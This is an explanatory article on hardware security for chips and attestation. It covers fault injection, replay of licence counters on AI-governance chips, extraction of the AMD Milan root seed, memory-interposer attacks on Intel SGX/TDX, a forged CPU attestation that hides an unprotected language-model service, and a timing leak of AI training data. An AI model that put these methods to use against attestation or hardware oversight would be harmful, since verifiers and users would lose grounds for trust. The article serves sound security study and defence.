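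Raspberry Pi had separately commissioned the security company Hextree to test the chip. Hextree found that electromagnetic pulses could corrupt antifuse values read early in start-up. It could also use two faults to make the boot ROM enter USB recovery mode without first locking part of the antifuse memory, which left that part readable and writable. Device makers can prevent this second attack by burning settings that disable USB recovery, but they then cannot update firmware over USB.

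The two remaining winners reached the secret by getting past secure boot:

- Marius Muench briefly lowered the supply voltage during a reboot command, which made the chip run unsigned code. The boot ROM had protection against faults in the code that accepts the command, but the code that carries it out assumed that its inputs were safe. Burning one setting disables the vulnerable kind of reboot.
- Kévin Courdesses exposed the back of the chip and used a laser pulse just before the signature check. The boot ROM then hashed a piece of properly signed firmware instead of the code it was about to run. Raspberry Pi had no mitigation for this attack.

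Fuses can therefore also help repair a boot ROM, if its designers included a setting that turns off the faulty feature. Raspberry Pi expected to need a new stepping to address Cullen's and Courdesses's attacks, and it has since produced a revised chip. The company also lowered its estimates of how well its fault detectors work, how hard it is to cause several faults in one run, and how much a laser attack costs. Courdesses had built his laser system on a limited budget.

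### Restoring an old copy of external memory

In a replay attack, an owner copies the contents of a separate flash chip and writes them back later. Encrypting or signing the data doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine and still passes those checks. Version fuses can stop replays of old firmware, but data that changes often is harder to protect.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Such a licence might allow a fixed number of operating hours. If the chip stored its count of used hours in external flash, the owner could save a copy of the count on the first day, run the chip for a month, then restore the copy and regain that month's hours.

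To detect this, the chip needs a record that the owner cannot roll back. It could burn a fuse every hour, but the fuses would run out quickly. Caliptra's reference design sets aside 256 fuses to track changes in a device's ownership state. At one per hour, that many would last less than eleven days.

Burning a fuse less often, such as once every hundred hours, would not work if the chip stored the count of hours between burns in external flash. The owner could restore the starting count every ninety-nine hours, and the chip would never burn the next fuse. A safer method is to burn the fuse first, allow a fixed block of use, and count the hours within that block in the chip's own working memory. If the power fails, the chip treats the whole block as used. For 256 fuses to last five years of continuous use, each block would have to be about a week long, so an honest owner could lose up to a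 week of paid use at every restart.

Some flash chips have their own counter that only goes up, and they share a secret key with the processor. The processor can request the latest count and check that the reply is authentic and not a replay of an earlier one. This allows far more updates than fuses do, but it makes the memory chip part of the root of trust. An owner who extracts the shared key could replace the memory with a device that returns any count they like. A remote server could keep the count instead, but the processor would have to contact it before each new block of use.

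## Attestation keys derived from a permanent secret

A counter in fuses can stop a chip from starting old firmware, but a remote party sees only the chip's signed statement. Suppose a manufacturer fixes a flaw in firmware version 9 by releasing version 10, and a customer or verifier wants to know that a remote machine runs the new version. The machine can send a report with its version number, but an owner who has exploited version 9 controls the code that writes the report and can make it write any number.

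Chipmakers rely on customers being able to check this. After fixing a flaw that let administrators load malicious microcode into its processors, AMD told customers that a protected virtual machine could confirm the fix through its attestation report. These reports are part of Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), AMD's trusted execution environment for virtual machines. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the chip, manages the keys that encrypt each virtual machine's memory and signs the reports.

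### One key for the life of the chip

In the original SEV, the secure processor derived its attestation key from a secret in the fuses and no other variable input, so every firmware version on a chip signed with the same key.

In *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed why this was a problem on Naples, the first generation of AMD's EPYC server processors. AMD had already fixed a flaw in how the secure processor's operating system checked signatures, but the Naples boot ROM accepted any version AMD had signed, including the flawed one. The researchers reinstalled the flawed version, used it to load their own firmware, and extracted the attestation keys of three chips. Updating those chips would not have changed their keys, so anyone holding a stolen key could sign a report that appeared to come from the latest firmware.

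A key from one chip also endangered customers on other machines. An administrator could use it to pass off a machine as a genuine SEV machine, ask for a customer's virtual machine to be moved to it, and decrypt the virtual machine's memory. A dishonest cloud provider could charge for SEV while running ordinary virtual machines, which use less memory because the provider can merge identical pages.

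AMD's defences at the time could not solve this. Customers could demand a minimum version of the SEV interface, but the firmware enforced that minimum, so altered firmware could ignore it. AMD could use fuses to revoke the key that had signed the flawed firmware, but a customer could not tell whether this had been done on a particular chip, and an attestation key stolen beforehand would still work. Buhren and colleagues proposed deriving the attestation key from the firmware versions as well as the fuse secret, so that a key stolen from old firmware could not pass for a current one.

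### A different key for each version

AMD adopted a similar scheme in SEV-SNP, a later form of SEV that it introduced with its third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. The scheme uses a hash function, SHA-384, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Each chip has a root seed in its fuses, and firmware with security version number *v* gets the seed

seed(*v*) = H^(255−*v*)(root),

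which means that the chip applies the hash function H to the root seed 255 − *v* times. Version numbers run from 0 to 255. Newer versions need fewer hashes, so their seeds lie closer to the root.

For version 10 the chip hashes the root seed 245 times, and for version 8 it hashes it 247 times. Therefore

seed(8) = H(H(seed(10))).

Anyone who has the version 10 seed can compute the version 8 seed with two hashes, but computing the version 10 seed from the version 8 seed would require inverting the hash function twice. An owner who reinstalls version 8 and takes full control of it can still write "10" in a report, but can't sign the report with the key that AMD has certified for version 10.

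A real report covers several pieces of firmware, each with its own version number. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) reconstructed the derivation from AMD's firmware. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The boot ROM reads the root seed from the fuses, and reads the version number *v* of the bootloader (the secure processor's first updatable code) from the bootloader's signed header.
2. It hashes the root seed 255 − *v* times to get seed(*v*).
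3. It puts eight zero bytes in front of seed(*v*) and hashes the result, which gives the starting seed for the next component.
4. It passes on this starting seed together with seed(*v* − 1), from which the firmware can compute the seeds of older bootloader versions. It withholds the root seed and all newer seeds.
5. The secure processor's firmware repeats the process for each remaining component, ending with the main processor's microcode.
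6. The firmware turns the final result into the private key that signs reports.

The zero bytes in step 3 prevent an attacker from offsetting a lower version number in one component with a higher one in another. Without them, only the total number of hashes would matter. A bootloader and SEV firmware that were both at version 10 would need 245 + 245 = 490 hashes. A bootloader at version 8 with SEV firmware labelled version 12 would also need 490 (247 + 243), so an attacker who controlled the old bootloader could get the key for the repaired one.

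Even with the zero bytes, someone who controls an old bootloader can choose any version numbers for the components that load after it. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* does not count this as a vulnerability, because the key still reveals that the bootloader is old, and nothing a compromised bootloader loads can be trusted anyway. But a verifier has to set a minimum version for every component, because a recent microcode version number can't be relied on if the bootloader is out of date.

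The proposal by Buhren and colleagues would have given each firmware version an unrelated key. AMD's chain lets new firmware produce the old keys too, which is useful during updates. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a machine may run new firmware before the certificate for its new key is available, and can sign with the old key in the meantime.

### What the root seed gives away

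If the version 9 seed leaks, AMD can release version 10, and verifiers can refuse anything older. No update helps if the root seed leaks, because whoever holds it can choose the number of hashes and compute the key for any version, including versions AMD has not yet written.

AMD's own server would certify those keys. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), the server makes certificates on request for a given chip and set of version numbers. Customers can request numbers higher than those of any released firmware, so that the certificate is ready when the update arrives. The server rejects numbers above the latest for each component, so presumably AMD raises the limit shortly before a release. A forger with the root seed could then have a certified key before honest owners had installed the update.

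An attacker can get the same power without reading the fuses by making the boot ROM accept firmware labelled version 255. The boot ROM then provides seeds from the start of the chain. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* demonstrated this with fault injection, disturbing the supply voltage while the boot ROM checked the key that authenticates the firmware. The attack took between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes on average, depending on the processor. It worked on the first three generations of EPYC, and on a Milan chip it yielded the attestation keys for all possible versions.

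AMD excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model. After 2021, a cloud customer could still reasonably rely on Milan if the provider prevented physical tampering with its servers. But a verifier who suspected the owner could not rely on it, because the owner could carry out the attack with one chip and a workbench.

### Extracting the seed with software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, combined two flaws to recover the root seed without physical access. They used EPYC 7413 (Milan) processors on a Tyan server motherboard running Ubuntu 22.04. Their attacker has administrator rights on the host and can rewrite the firmware in its flash chip, for example through the server's remote management controller.

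One is in how Milan's boot ROM handles encrypted firmware. AMD's signature covers the firmware in its encrypted form, so if an attacker substitutes a different decryption key, the signature still passes but the processor runs code AMD never approved. Milan authenticates the decryption key using a secret stored in the boot ROM. But that secret is the same in every Milan chip, so an attacker who extracts it from one chip can defeat the check on all of them. First-generation EPYC chips avoid the problem because their signature covers the decrypted firmware. Chips based on Zen 4 and Zen 5, AMD's later processor designs, avoid it by also checking a hash of the decrypted firmware.

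AMD had listed this flaw in November 2021 without technical details. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-26315* (2021), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies it as insufficient verification of data authenticity. Shen and Qin were the first to show that it could be exploited, and named their attack MilanLaunchy.

AMD could not patch the flaw in 2021 because it could not change the boot ROM, so it stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the bootloader's security version number. Milan has no rollback protection for the bootloader, so an owner can always reinstall the old one and run the attack. But the boot ROM then derives the seed for the old version, and the attacker cannot compute the seed for a newer version. Because the keys depend on the version, a remote party can refuse any chip running the old bootloader. Shen and Qin consider this mitigation cryptographically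 effective.

This helped only people who checked attestation reports. Threadripper PRO 59x5WX workstation processors have the same flawed boot ROM but no versioned key. Shen and Qin warn that someone in the supply chain could plant code in the flash of these machines, or of EPYC servers whose owners do not use SEV-SNP. For the Threadripper chips, AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) recommends preventing unauthorized changes to the flash where the platform allows it. The notice also calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that is impossible on modern firmware. This is true, but it does not protect a machine if the attacker can choose which firmware it runs.

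The other flaw, which Shen and Qin call BadFuse, is in how the chip protects its fuses. The boot ROM blocks all reads of the root seed before the bootloader starts, and they confirmed that this works. But a separate circuit burns the fuses, and on Milan the bootloader can use that circuit to burn the fuses that hold the seed.

An attacker who can write to the fuses can learn the secret seed without reading it, because a fuse can change only from 0 to 1. Burning a bit that is already 1 has no effect, while burning a 0 changes the seed and every key derived from it. The attacker can therefore work out a bit's original value by observing whether the derived key changes. AMD had designed an error-correcting code and a checksum for the seed, which could have made the chip reject such changes, but both were switched off.

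Shen and Qin also found an undocumented set of fuses for the hash of a substitute root key. If these fuses are not blank, the boot ROM trusts the substitute instead of AMD's key. An attacker who burns in the hash of their own key can sign firmware labelled version 255 and obtain the top of the chain, as in the voltage attack.

Both methods permanently alter the chip. Recovering the seed bit by bit leaves all 256 of its bits set to 1, so the chip's signatures would no longer match AMD's certificates. A forger no longer needs the chip, however, because keys derived from the recovered seed still match the old certificates.

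### AMD's reply and the proposed remedies

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026. AMD asked them to keep it secret until 24 February, then extended the date to 12 May because Threadripper PRO was also affected. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied on 29 April that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary". AMD reasoned that BadFuse requires MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's notice about MilanLaunchy, published on 12 May, does not mention the fuses.

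AMD is right that the attack, as demonstrated, needs MilanLaunchy first. But the 2021 mitigation left MilanLaunchy in the hardware and made it tolerable for SEV-SNP users by assuming that old firmware could never reach the root seed. BadFuse breaks that assumption. Asad and colleagues likewise describe the initial flaw as patched, which is true only while the owner keeps the newer firmware installed.

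The demonstration covers only Milan. Later EPYC chips do not have the decryption flaw, so an attacker would need another way to run code on the secure processor. Shen and Qin did not test whether the fuses in those chips have the same gap. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* reports a way to run code that requires physical access and affects several EPYC series, including two newer than Milan. AMD released mitigations in December 2025. It is unknown whether this method could have given an attacker the root seed on the newer chips.

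For future chips, Shen and Qin recommend blocking writes to the seed fuses, enforcing the error checks and removing the substitute root key. They also suggest deriving the attestation key from a hash of the firmware, as *One Glitch to Rule Them All* proposed in 2021 and as Caliptra does. Malicious firmware labelled version 255 would then receive secrets specific to itself, which could not be used to impersonate AMD's firmware.

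With this design, every change to the firmware, even one unrelated to security, would produce a new key, and new firmware could no longer sign with the key of an older version. The design would also give no protection once the root seed had leaked, because anyone who had the seed could feed the hash of genuine firmware into the same calculation. Milan cannot adopt it because its boot ROM performs the first step of the derivation.

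### What a valid signature from Milan still shows

A report with a valid Milan signature shows that the signer had either a genuine Milan chip or the seed from one. It no longer proves which firmware the machine runs, which code the virtual machine started with, or whether memory encryption is on, because someone with the seed can put any values in these fields. A verifier can't fix this by requiring a newer firmware version or by sending a random number for the chip to include in its report, because software with the seed can sign a report containing both.

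The severity depends on whom the remote party distrusts. A customer who trusts the cloud provider's administrators but worries about other tenants can still rely on a Milan attestation report to some extent, because the attack requires control of the host and its firmware. A verifier checking on the machine's owner should trust the report no more than a claim from the owner.

The chip identifier in each report offers a small safeguard. A stolen seed can impersonate only the chip it came from, so if an owner used one seed to simulate a thousand machines, all their reports would carry the same identifier, and a verifier who kept a list of identifiers would notice. But SEV-SNP also lets cloud providers load their own key, whose certificates omit the chip identifier. According to Shen and Qin, the chip receives this key over a channel protected by its versioned key, so the loaded key is no more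 secure than the root seed.

### Revoking one chip or a whole product line

AMD publishes a list of revoked certificates, but it cannot use the list to single out a chip whose seed has leaked. The list identifies certificates by serial number, and AMD gives every versioned-key certificate the serial number zero. According to the documentation for Google's *SEV Guest*, a software library for checking attestation reports, the list was empty when the documentation was written. After discussions with AMD, Google expected that the list would never include an individual chip's key. The library does not check the list by default.

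AMD could instead stop issuing certificates for the chip, but each certificate is valid for seven years, so a forger could keep presenting a saved copy. Verifiers could keep their own list of bad chip identifiers, which would work for reports that include an identifier. But they would first have to learn which seeds had leaked. Unlike Buhren and colleagues, who told AMD which keys they had extracted, an owner planning to forge reports would keep the extraction secret.

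Revoking a whole product line is technically simpler. A single intermediate key signs the versioned-key certificates for all Milan chips, and AMD could add that key to the revocation list. Google expected AMD to do this only in very rare circumstances. Every uncompromised Milan machine would lose its attestation along with the compromised ones, and verifiers that ignored the list would be unaffected. AMD could create a new intermediate key and certify the chips again, but their root seeds would not change, so any stolen seed would become valid again too.

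AMD's Siena processors use the same root and intermediate keys as its Genoa processors, so revoking Genoa's would disable both. However, revoking Milan's intermediate key would not revoke the keys that cloud providers load themselves, because AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) assigns those keys' certificates to a separate intermediate key.

A verifier can refuse all reports from Milan chips without waiting for AMD. Someone with a Milan seed could not get around this by posing as a Genoa chip, because a different AMD key signs Genoa's certificates. But honest owners of Milan servers would have to buy new processors before the verifier would accept their reports.

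## Memory encryption that lets attestation keys be stolen

Shen and Qin needed two hardware flaws to recover AMD's root seed. On Intel's server processors, someone with physical access to the memory modules can steal an attestation key without finding a software bug. The weakness comes from a deliberate design choice in how these processors encrypt main memory. AMD's server processors encrypt memory in much the same way.

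Main memory is on separate modules from the processor, so data travels between them over exposed wiring. A trusted execution environment encrypts its data before the data leaves the processor. Intel has two such environments: Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which protects individual programs in areas called enclaves, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects whole virtual machines. In both, software in an enclave signs the attestation statements, so the attestation keys pass through main memory.

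### How repeated ciphertext reveals a key

Intel's servers encrypt memory in 16-byte blocks with a standard method called AES-XTS. In simplified form,

C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T,

where P is the data, C is the ciphertext, E is encryption with a secret key, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits by giving 1 wherever they differ. The processor computes T from the block's address using a second secret key, so the same data at two addresses gives two different ciphertexts. But nothing in the formula changes over time. Until the keys change, normally at a restart, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Intel (2026) calls this kind of encryption a "codebook".

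An observer without the keys cannot decrypt a block but can recognise one that has appeared before. Suppose a program processes a secret number two bits at a time. It first prepares four values, numbered 0 to 3, and writes each in turn to the same slot in memory. Then, for each two-bit digit of the secret, it copies the matching value into that slot. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened.

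| Stage | Value in the slot | Ciphertext under fixed encryption | Ciphertext if encryption changes with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 0 | 7c | 7c |
| Preparation | 1 | e1 | e1 |
| Preparation | 2 | 3a | 3a |
| Preparation | 3 | 95 | 95 |
| First secret digit | 2 | 3a | d8 |
| Second secret digit | 0 | 7c | 41 |
| Third secret digit | 2 | 3a | 0f |

The observer sees only the ciphertexts, but knows from the published code that the program prepares the values in order. Under fixed encryption, 3a must therefore stand for 2 and 7c for 0. The secret digits are 2, 0 and 2, which is 10 00 10 in binary, or 34 in decimal. In the last column no ciphertext repeats, so the observer learns nothing.

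ECDSA, a widely used signature method, relies on a secret number of this kind. The signer picks a new number *k* for every signature and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the message, *n* is a public constant, and *r* and *s* form the signature. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange this to get the private key:

d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n.

With toy values n = 101, h = 20, r = 7, s = 100 and k = 34, s × k − h is 3,380, which leaves a remainder of 47 when divided by 101. The inverse of 7 is 29, because 7 × 29 leaves a remainder of 1. The private key is 47 × 29 mod 101, which is 50. The same calculation works on real values, which have hundreds of bits, and one signature is enough to recover the key.

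Cryptographic libraries already try to hide secret numbers by taking the same steps in the same time whatever their values, but this does not help when an observer can recognise the values themselves. Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, describes recovering keys from such constant-time code on AMD processors, using only software that could read the encrypted memory. AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading the encrypted memory, and Intel's processors block such reads too. These controls work inside the processor, so they do not stop a device attached to the memory wiring from reading it.

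### The cost of changing the encryption with every write

Intel's original SGX, for desktop and laptop processors, did not have this weakness. It kept a counter for each block of memory, increased the counter at every write and included it in the encryption, so writing the same data twice gave two different ciphertexts.

The processor needs the counters to decrypt, but cannot store them all on the chip. Counters in main memory are open to replay attacks, like those in external flash. SGX therefore protected the counters with further counters, in a tree whose top level stayed on the chip. The processor sometimes had to fetch several levels of the tree from memory before it could read a block, which slowed programs that used a lot of protected memory.

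Early enclaves were mostly meant for small secrets, such as a password vault or the data for matching a fingerprint, so Intel could accept this. But cloud customers wanted to put whole applications in enclaves. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, according to *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a design paper that Intel first published in 2021. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) says that Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, 2,048 times as much. Three more levels would give only 512 times as much, so the tree would need four, unless Intel greatly enlarged the storage on the chip. The counters also take up memory. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, the lowest level alone would use 64 of the 512 megabytes, but 128 gigabytes of the terabyte.

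Intel removed the tree from the server version, which left only a small delay on each memory access. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that, against hardware attacks, the new encryption would not detect altered or replayed data and would keep data secret only from someone who saw the ciphertext once. That is enough against a thief who pulls out the memory modules and copies their contents, but not against the machine's owner, who can watch the same addresses for as long as it runs.

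### The attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in 2025 each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the processor. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory.

WireTap's interposer only monitors memory signals. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used it to match ciphertexts with the original data, much as in the table above. Battering RAM's interposer alters the signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker reach protected data through an unprotected address. KU Leuven says the device cost its researchers and their colleagues in Birmingham less than 50 euros. According to Intel (2025), Battering RAM let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will, and both it and WireTap could be used against SGX attestation keys.

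Battering RAM followed BadRAM, a 2024 attack that also made two addresses overlap. Intel and AMD had responded to BadRAM with software fixes, including checks for overlapping addresses when the machine starts. Battering RAM evades such a check by creating the overlap later. The fixes blocked BadRAM, but the encryption still accepted old ciphertext as current.

Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to tap. TEE.fail, by the group behind WireTap, showed in October 2025 that it can still be tapped. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, including outdated signal analysers, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Their equipment could monitor only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least sixteen DDR5 channels to enable SGX or TDX. One channel was enough because the server's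 owner controls the operating system, which decides where in memory the data goes.

On fifth-generation Xeon processors, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel derives from a secret in the fuses and certifies for each machine. The processor uses this key to certify the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. Someone who has it can certify their own signing key and forge any report on any computer. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

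The machines had the attestation status "UpToDate", meaning they were running Intel's current security updates. Because the newest version is vulnerable too, a verifier can't deal with the problem by refusing old firmware versions, as it could at first with a flaw in AMD's Milan chips. Even if an update gave a machine a new key, the owner could extract it in the same way.

The group also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors with ciphertext hiding turned on. They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, running inside a protected virtual machine. This exposes customers' secrets but does not by itself let an attacker forge AMD attestation reports, because the secure processor holds the key that signs them.

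Applications can make the damage worse by sharing keys. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts inside SGX, gives every validating machine the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by attacking the enclave on one machine, without needing Intel's attestation key.

### Why a flaw in a CPU undermines a claim about a GPU

A customer who sends a confidential prompt to a remote GPU connects to a virtual machine on the CPU. Software there checks the GPU's attestation, sets up encryption keys with the GPU and passes on the prompt. The GPU's attestation can show that a genuine Nvidia GPU is in its protected mode, but the customer relies on the CPU's attestation to know that the software in the virtual machine is protected and is using that GPU.

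Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's attestation with a stolen key, then presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, although that computer was not doing the work. They did not have to break into the GPU or steal a key from Nvidia.

The researchers demonstrated this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software inside TDX. One hosted interactive programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran unprotected. The machine's owner could have read users' prompts or changed the answers.

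Sending a fresh random number for the GPU to sign would not prevent this, because the owner could forward the number to the other GPU and return its reply. Proving that the GPU was in the same machine would not be enough either, because the keys for the encrypted link between CPU and GPU are also in the virtual machine, and the owner can read them if the virtual machine is unprotected. A verifier therefore also needs a CPU it can trust to establish which model a GPU ran, or on whose data.

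### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD both say that these attacks fall outside what their products are meant to prevent. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations. Intel said it would not issue a CVE entry for the two DDR4 attacks, and it did not change its position after TEE.fail.

Asad and colleagues defend this boundary, arguing that the attacks confirm that physical tampering belongs outside the threat model. A cloud company usually both houses the hardware and runs the hypervisor, and they say AMD's design trusts the company to do the first but not the second. This distinction is useful against an administrator working remotely or an attacker who has broken into the hypervisor, since neither can attach an interposer.

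Vendors do little to explain this distinction when they describe their products to customers. Johnson and colleagues wrote that hardware owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us". Kodalapura, in an Intel article, lists "simple physical attack protection", including against memory probing, among TDX's main security objectives. AMD tells customers in a document on its security features that memory encryption helps ensure that attackers with access to physical memory cannot read the data. These statements are defensible if the attacker copies the memory once, but few customers would guess that they stop being true if the attacker keeps watching it.

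Chuang and colleagues note that some blockchain networks accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. These networks rely on protection against the machine's owner, which the vendors do not claim to offer. Ordinary cloud customers are less exposed because large data centres guard their servers, but KU Leuven notes that maintenance staff or a government might still gain access.

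The vendors disclosed these limits, Intel four years before the attacks. The disclosure is more useful for assigning blame than for deciding what to trust. A verifier that uses attestation to check on a machine's owner can't also rely on that owner to guard the machine. Intel suggests that owners use platform certificates to show which machines they control, but this helps only if the verifier already trusts the owner to guard those machines.

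### Why firmware cannot change the encryption

According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine. The engine is a circuit that all data passes through between the processor and its memory. A microcode update can turn on a mode that the circuit already has but cannot add a new one. Restoring the old SGX protection would require circuits to update and check the counters, and space on the chip for the top of the tree.

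Some newer Xeon processors have another mode, which stores a short check value with each 64 bytes of memory. Intel says this mode gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. But the check value is stored in the same memory as the data, so an attacker who can replay one can replay both. Intel lists the mode as giving no protection against physical replay. The mode also leaves the encryption unchanged, so it does not stop an interposer that only reads memory traffic.

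Programs can protect individual secrets by mixing in new random data at every write. If half of each 16-byte block were random, the same secret would almost never produce the same ciphertext twice, but storing it would take twice as much memory. Reusing one random value would not work, because the ciphertexts would still repeat. Every program that handles secrets would need this change, because protecting only Intel's signing software would leave other keys, such as Secret Network's, exposed.

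A full repair therefore needs a new processor, and it is unclear whether one is coming. AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the new features of its EPYC 9006 processors, known as Venice. The first servers with them were due in the last quarter of 2026, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026). Neither AMD nor StorageReview explains whether the mitigations change the memory encryption, and the phrase could equally refer to better detection of voltage faults. In April 2026, Intel still described its memory protections as using AES-XTS in every mode. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026, partly because Intel has discontinued the only version of SGX that resisted these attacks.

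## What can be repaired on chips already sold and what waits for new silicon

No update can change the memory encryption circuit in a server processor, but manufacturers can work around some other permanent flaws without replacing the chip. The most durable workaround is a patch slot, a group of spare fuses that override a few instructions in the boot ROM. Burning a fuse is permanent, so the repair survives a restart and the owner cannot remove it.

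### Patching a boot ROM with fuses

Nvidia's Tegra X1 has patch slots, which volunteers who study the Nintendo Switch have documented in Switchbrew's *Fuse registers*. Early in start-up, the boot ROM reads the patch fuses and uses them to set up a circuit. Each patch is an address and a two-byte replacement. When the processor fetches the instruction at that address, the circuit returns the replacement instead, leaving the ROM unchanged.

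Two bytes hold only one short instruction, so for a longer correction, the replacement instruction sends the processor to a small routine that also comes from the fuses. On the Switch, these routines and the code that chooses between them take up 332 bytes. One stops an oversized program from overflowing memory when the console wakes from sleep, and others adjust USB settings or turn on clocks for newer hardware.

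The Switch already had twelve patches, and seems to have had no slot left, when the factory added one for the USB flaw in recovery mode. In the second batch of repaired consoles, the fix replaced an older patch that dealt with a USB status signal. The new patch changes one instruction so that the upper eight bits of the requested length are always zero, which limits a connected computer to requesting 255 bytes instead of 65,535. Nvidia was fortunate that such a small change was enough, because a rewritten USB driver would not have fit. Consoles already sold could not receive the patch because the factory had locked their patch fuses.

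A designer could leave the patch slots open so that owners can install patches later, though GCVE warns that fuse patches are limited in size and number. The chip would then have to check that each patch came from the manufacturer. No patch could correct a mistake in that check or in anything that runs before it, because a patch has no effect until the chip accepts it. Patch slots are more useful for code that runs later, such as a recovery mode.

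The patch mechanism can also be faulty. GCVE gives an example from a chip design used in HACK@DAC 2021, a hardware security contest. The design had an ordinary boot ROM, a patchable one and a switch to choose between them, but one line of the design connected both positions of the switch to the ordinary ROM. A chip built this way would start normally, so its manufacturer might not notice the mistake until it needed the first patch.

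### Repairing a broken update check

Microcode updates can correct more than a dozen instructions, and manufacturers can send them to processors already in use. But the processor has to reject updates from anyone else, and AMD's Zen processors failed to do so.

AMD signs its microcode with RSA. Each update includes the public key for checking the signature, and the processor compares a short fingerprint of that key with a built-in value. AMD computed the fingerprint with AES-CMAC, a method designed for parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the secret key can construct different data with the same fingerprint. AMD used the same secret key across many processors, so extracting it from one chip would have been enough to forge fingerprints for all of them.

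Attackers did not need to extract the key from the earlier generations. In *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Bryant (2026) reports that Google researchers found Zen 1 to Zen 4 used an example key printed in a NIST publication, which let them create their own public keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's. Bryant works for Intel, AMD's competitor, and uses the case to promote Intel's testing. But Google also blamed an insecure hash function, and AMD acknowledged improper signature verification in the processor's "ROM microcode patch loader".

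To demonstrate the flaw CVE-2024-56161, Google released microcode that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. The microcode also marked the result as invalid so that correctly written programs would ignore it. An attacker with administrator rights could have used the same flaw to break into virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP.

AMD could not edit the faulty check in ROM, but it could replace the check before an attacker could exploit it. TechSpot reports that the AMD Secure Processor installs a new routine, based on a secure hash function, before the main processor cores can load any microcode. The faulty routine stays in the chip, so the repair has to run again each time the machine starts.

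Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, according to the Google advisory reproduced by Solar Designer (2025) in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. Public disclosure followed on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report. In April, AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products and was aiming to release the last server and embedded fixes that month and in May.

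The fix has to be part of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor, which AMD supplies through computer and motherboard makers. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update alone cannot complete the repair. A machine with an old BIOS cannot verify the new signature format, so it cannot load newer microcode. AMD arranged for such machines to fall back on the last compatible microcode, from 27 October 2025, which leaves them with the original flaw and without any microcode fixes released since.

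A restart clears malicious microcode, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches critical Zen 5 microcode bug* notes, but the attacker may also have planted something that reloads it. That would reconcile TechSpot's statement that an attack does not survive a power cycle with Bryant's warning of malware that persists after a reboot.

The repair protects an owner who installs the new BIOS and keeps it. An owner may be able to restore the flaw by reinstalling the old BIOS, so a remote party has to check the version through attestation. AMD lists a version value to look for on its Milan and Genoa processors, but none on the older Naples and Rome, which predate SEV-SNP. On Milan, an owner who has recovered the chip's root seed through the fuse-writing flaw can forge the attested version.

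### Slowing a circuit or switching it off

Sometimes neither a fuse nor microcode can correct a circuit, and the owner can only stop using it or slow it down until the flaw no longer matters. Researchers at North Carolina State University found such a flaw in Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), circuits that speed up matrix multiplication in AI models. Intel has included AMX in its server CPUs since fourth-generation Xeon.

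The processor cuts power to unused parts of AMX to save electricity. Restoring the power takes time, so another program on the machine can measure the delay and infer whether AMX was recently active. The researchers named this leak GATEBLEED.

The timing can reveal private information because some AI models do different amounts of work for different inputs. For example, a model may take a shortcut when it is confident, and it is often more confident about data from its training set. NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data* reports that the researchers could tell with 81% accuracy whether a transformer model had trained on a given item. When they concluded that an item was in the training data, they were right 89% of the time. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many specialised parts, they identified the chosen parts every time.

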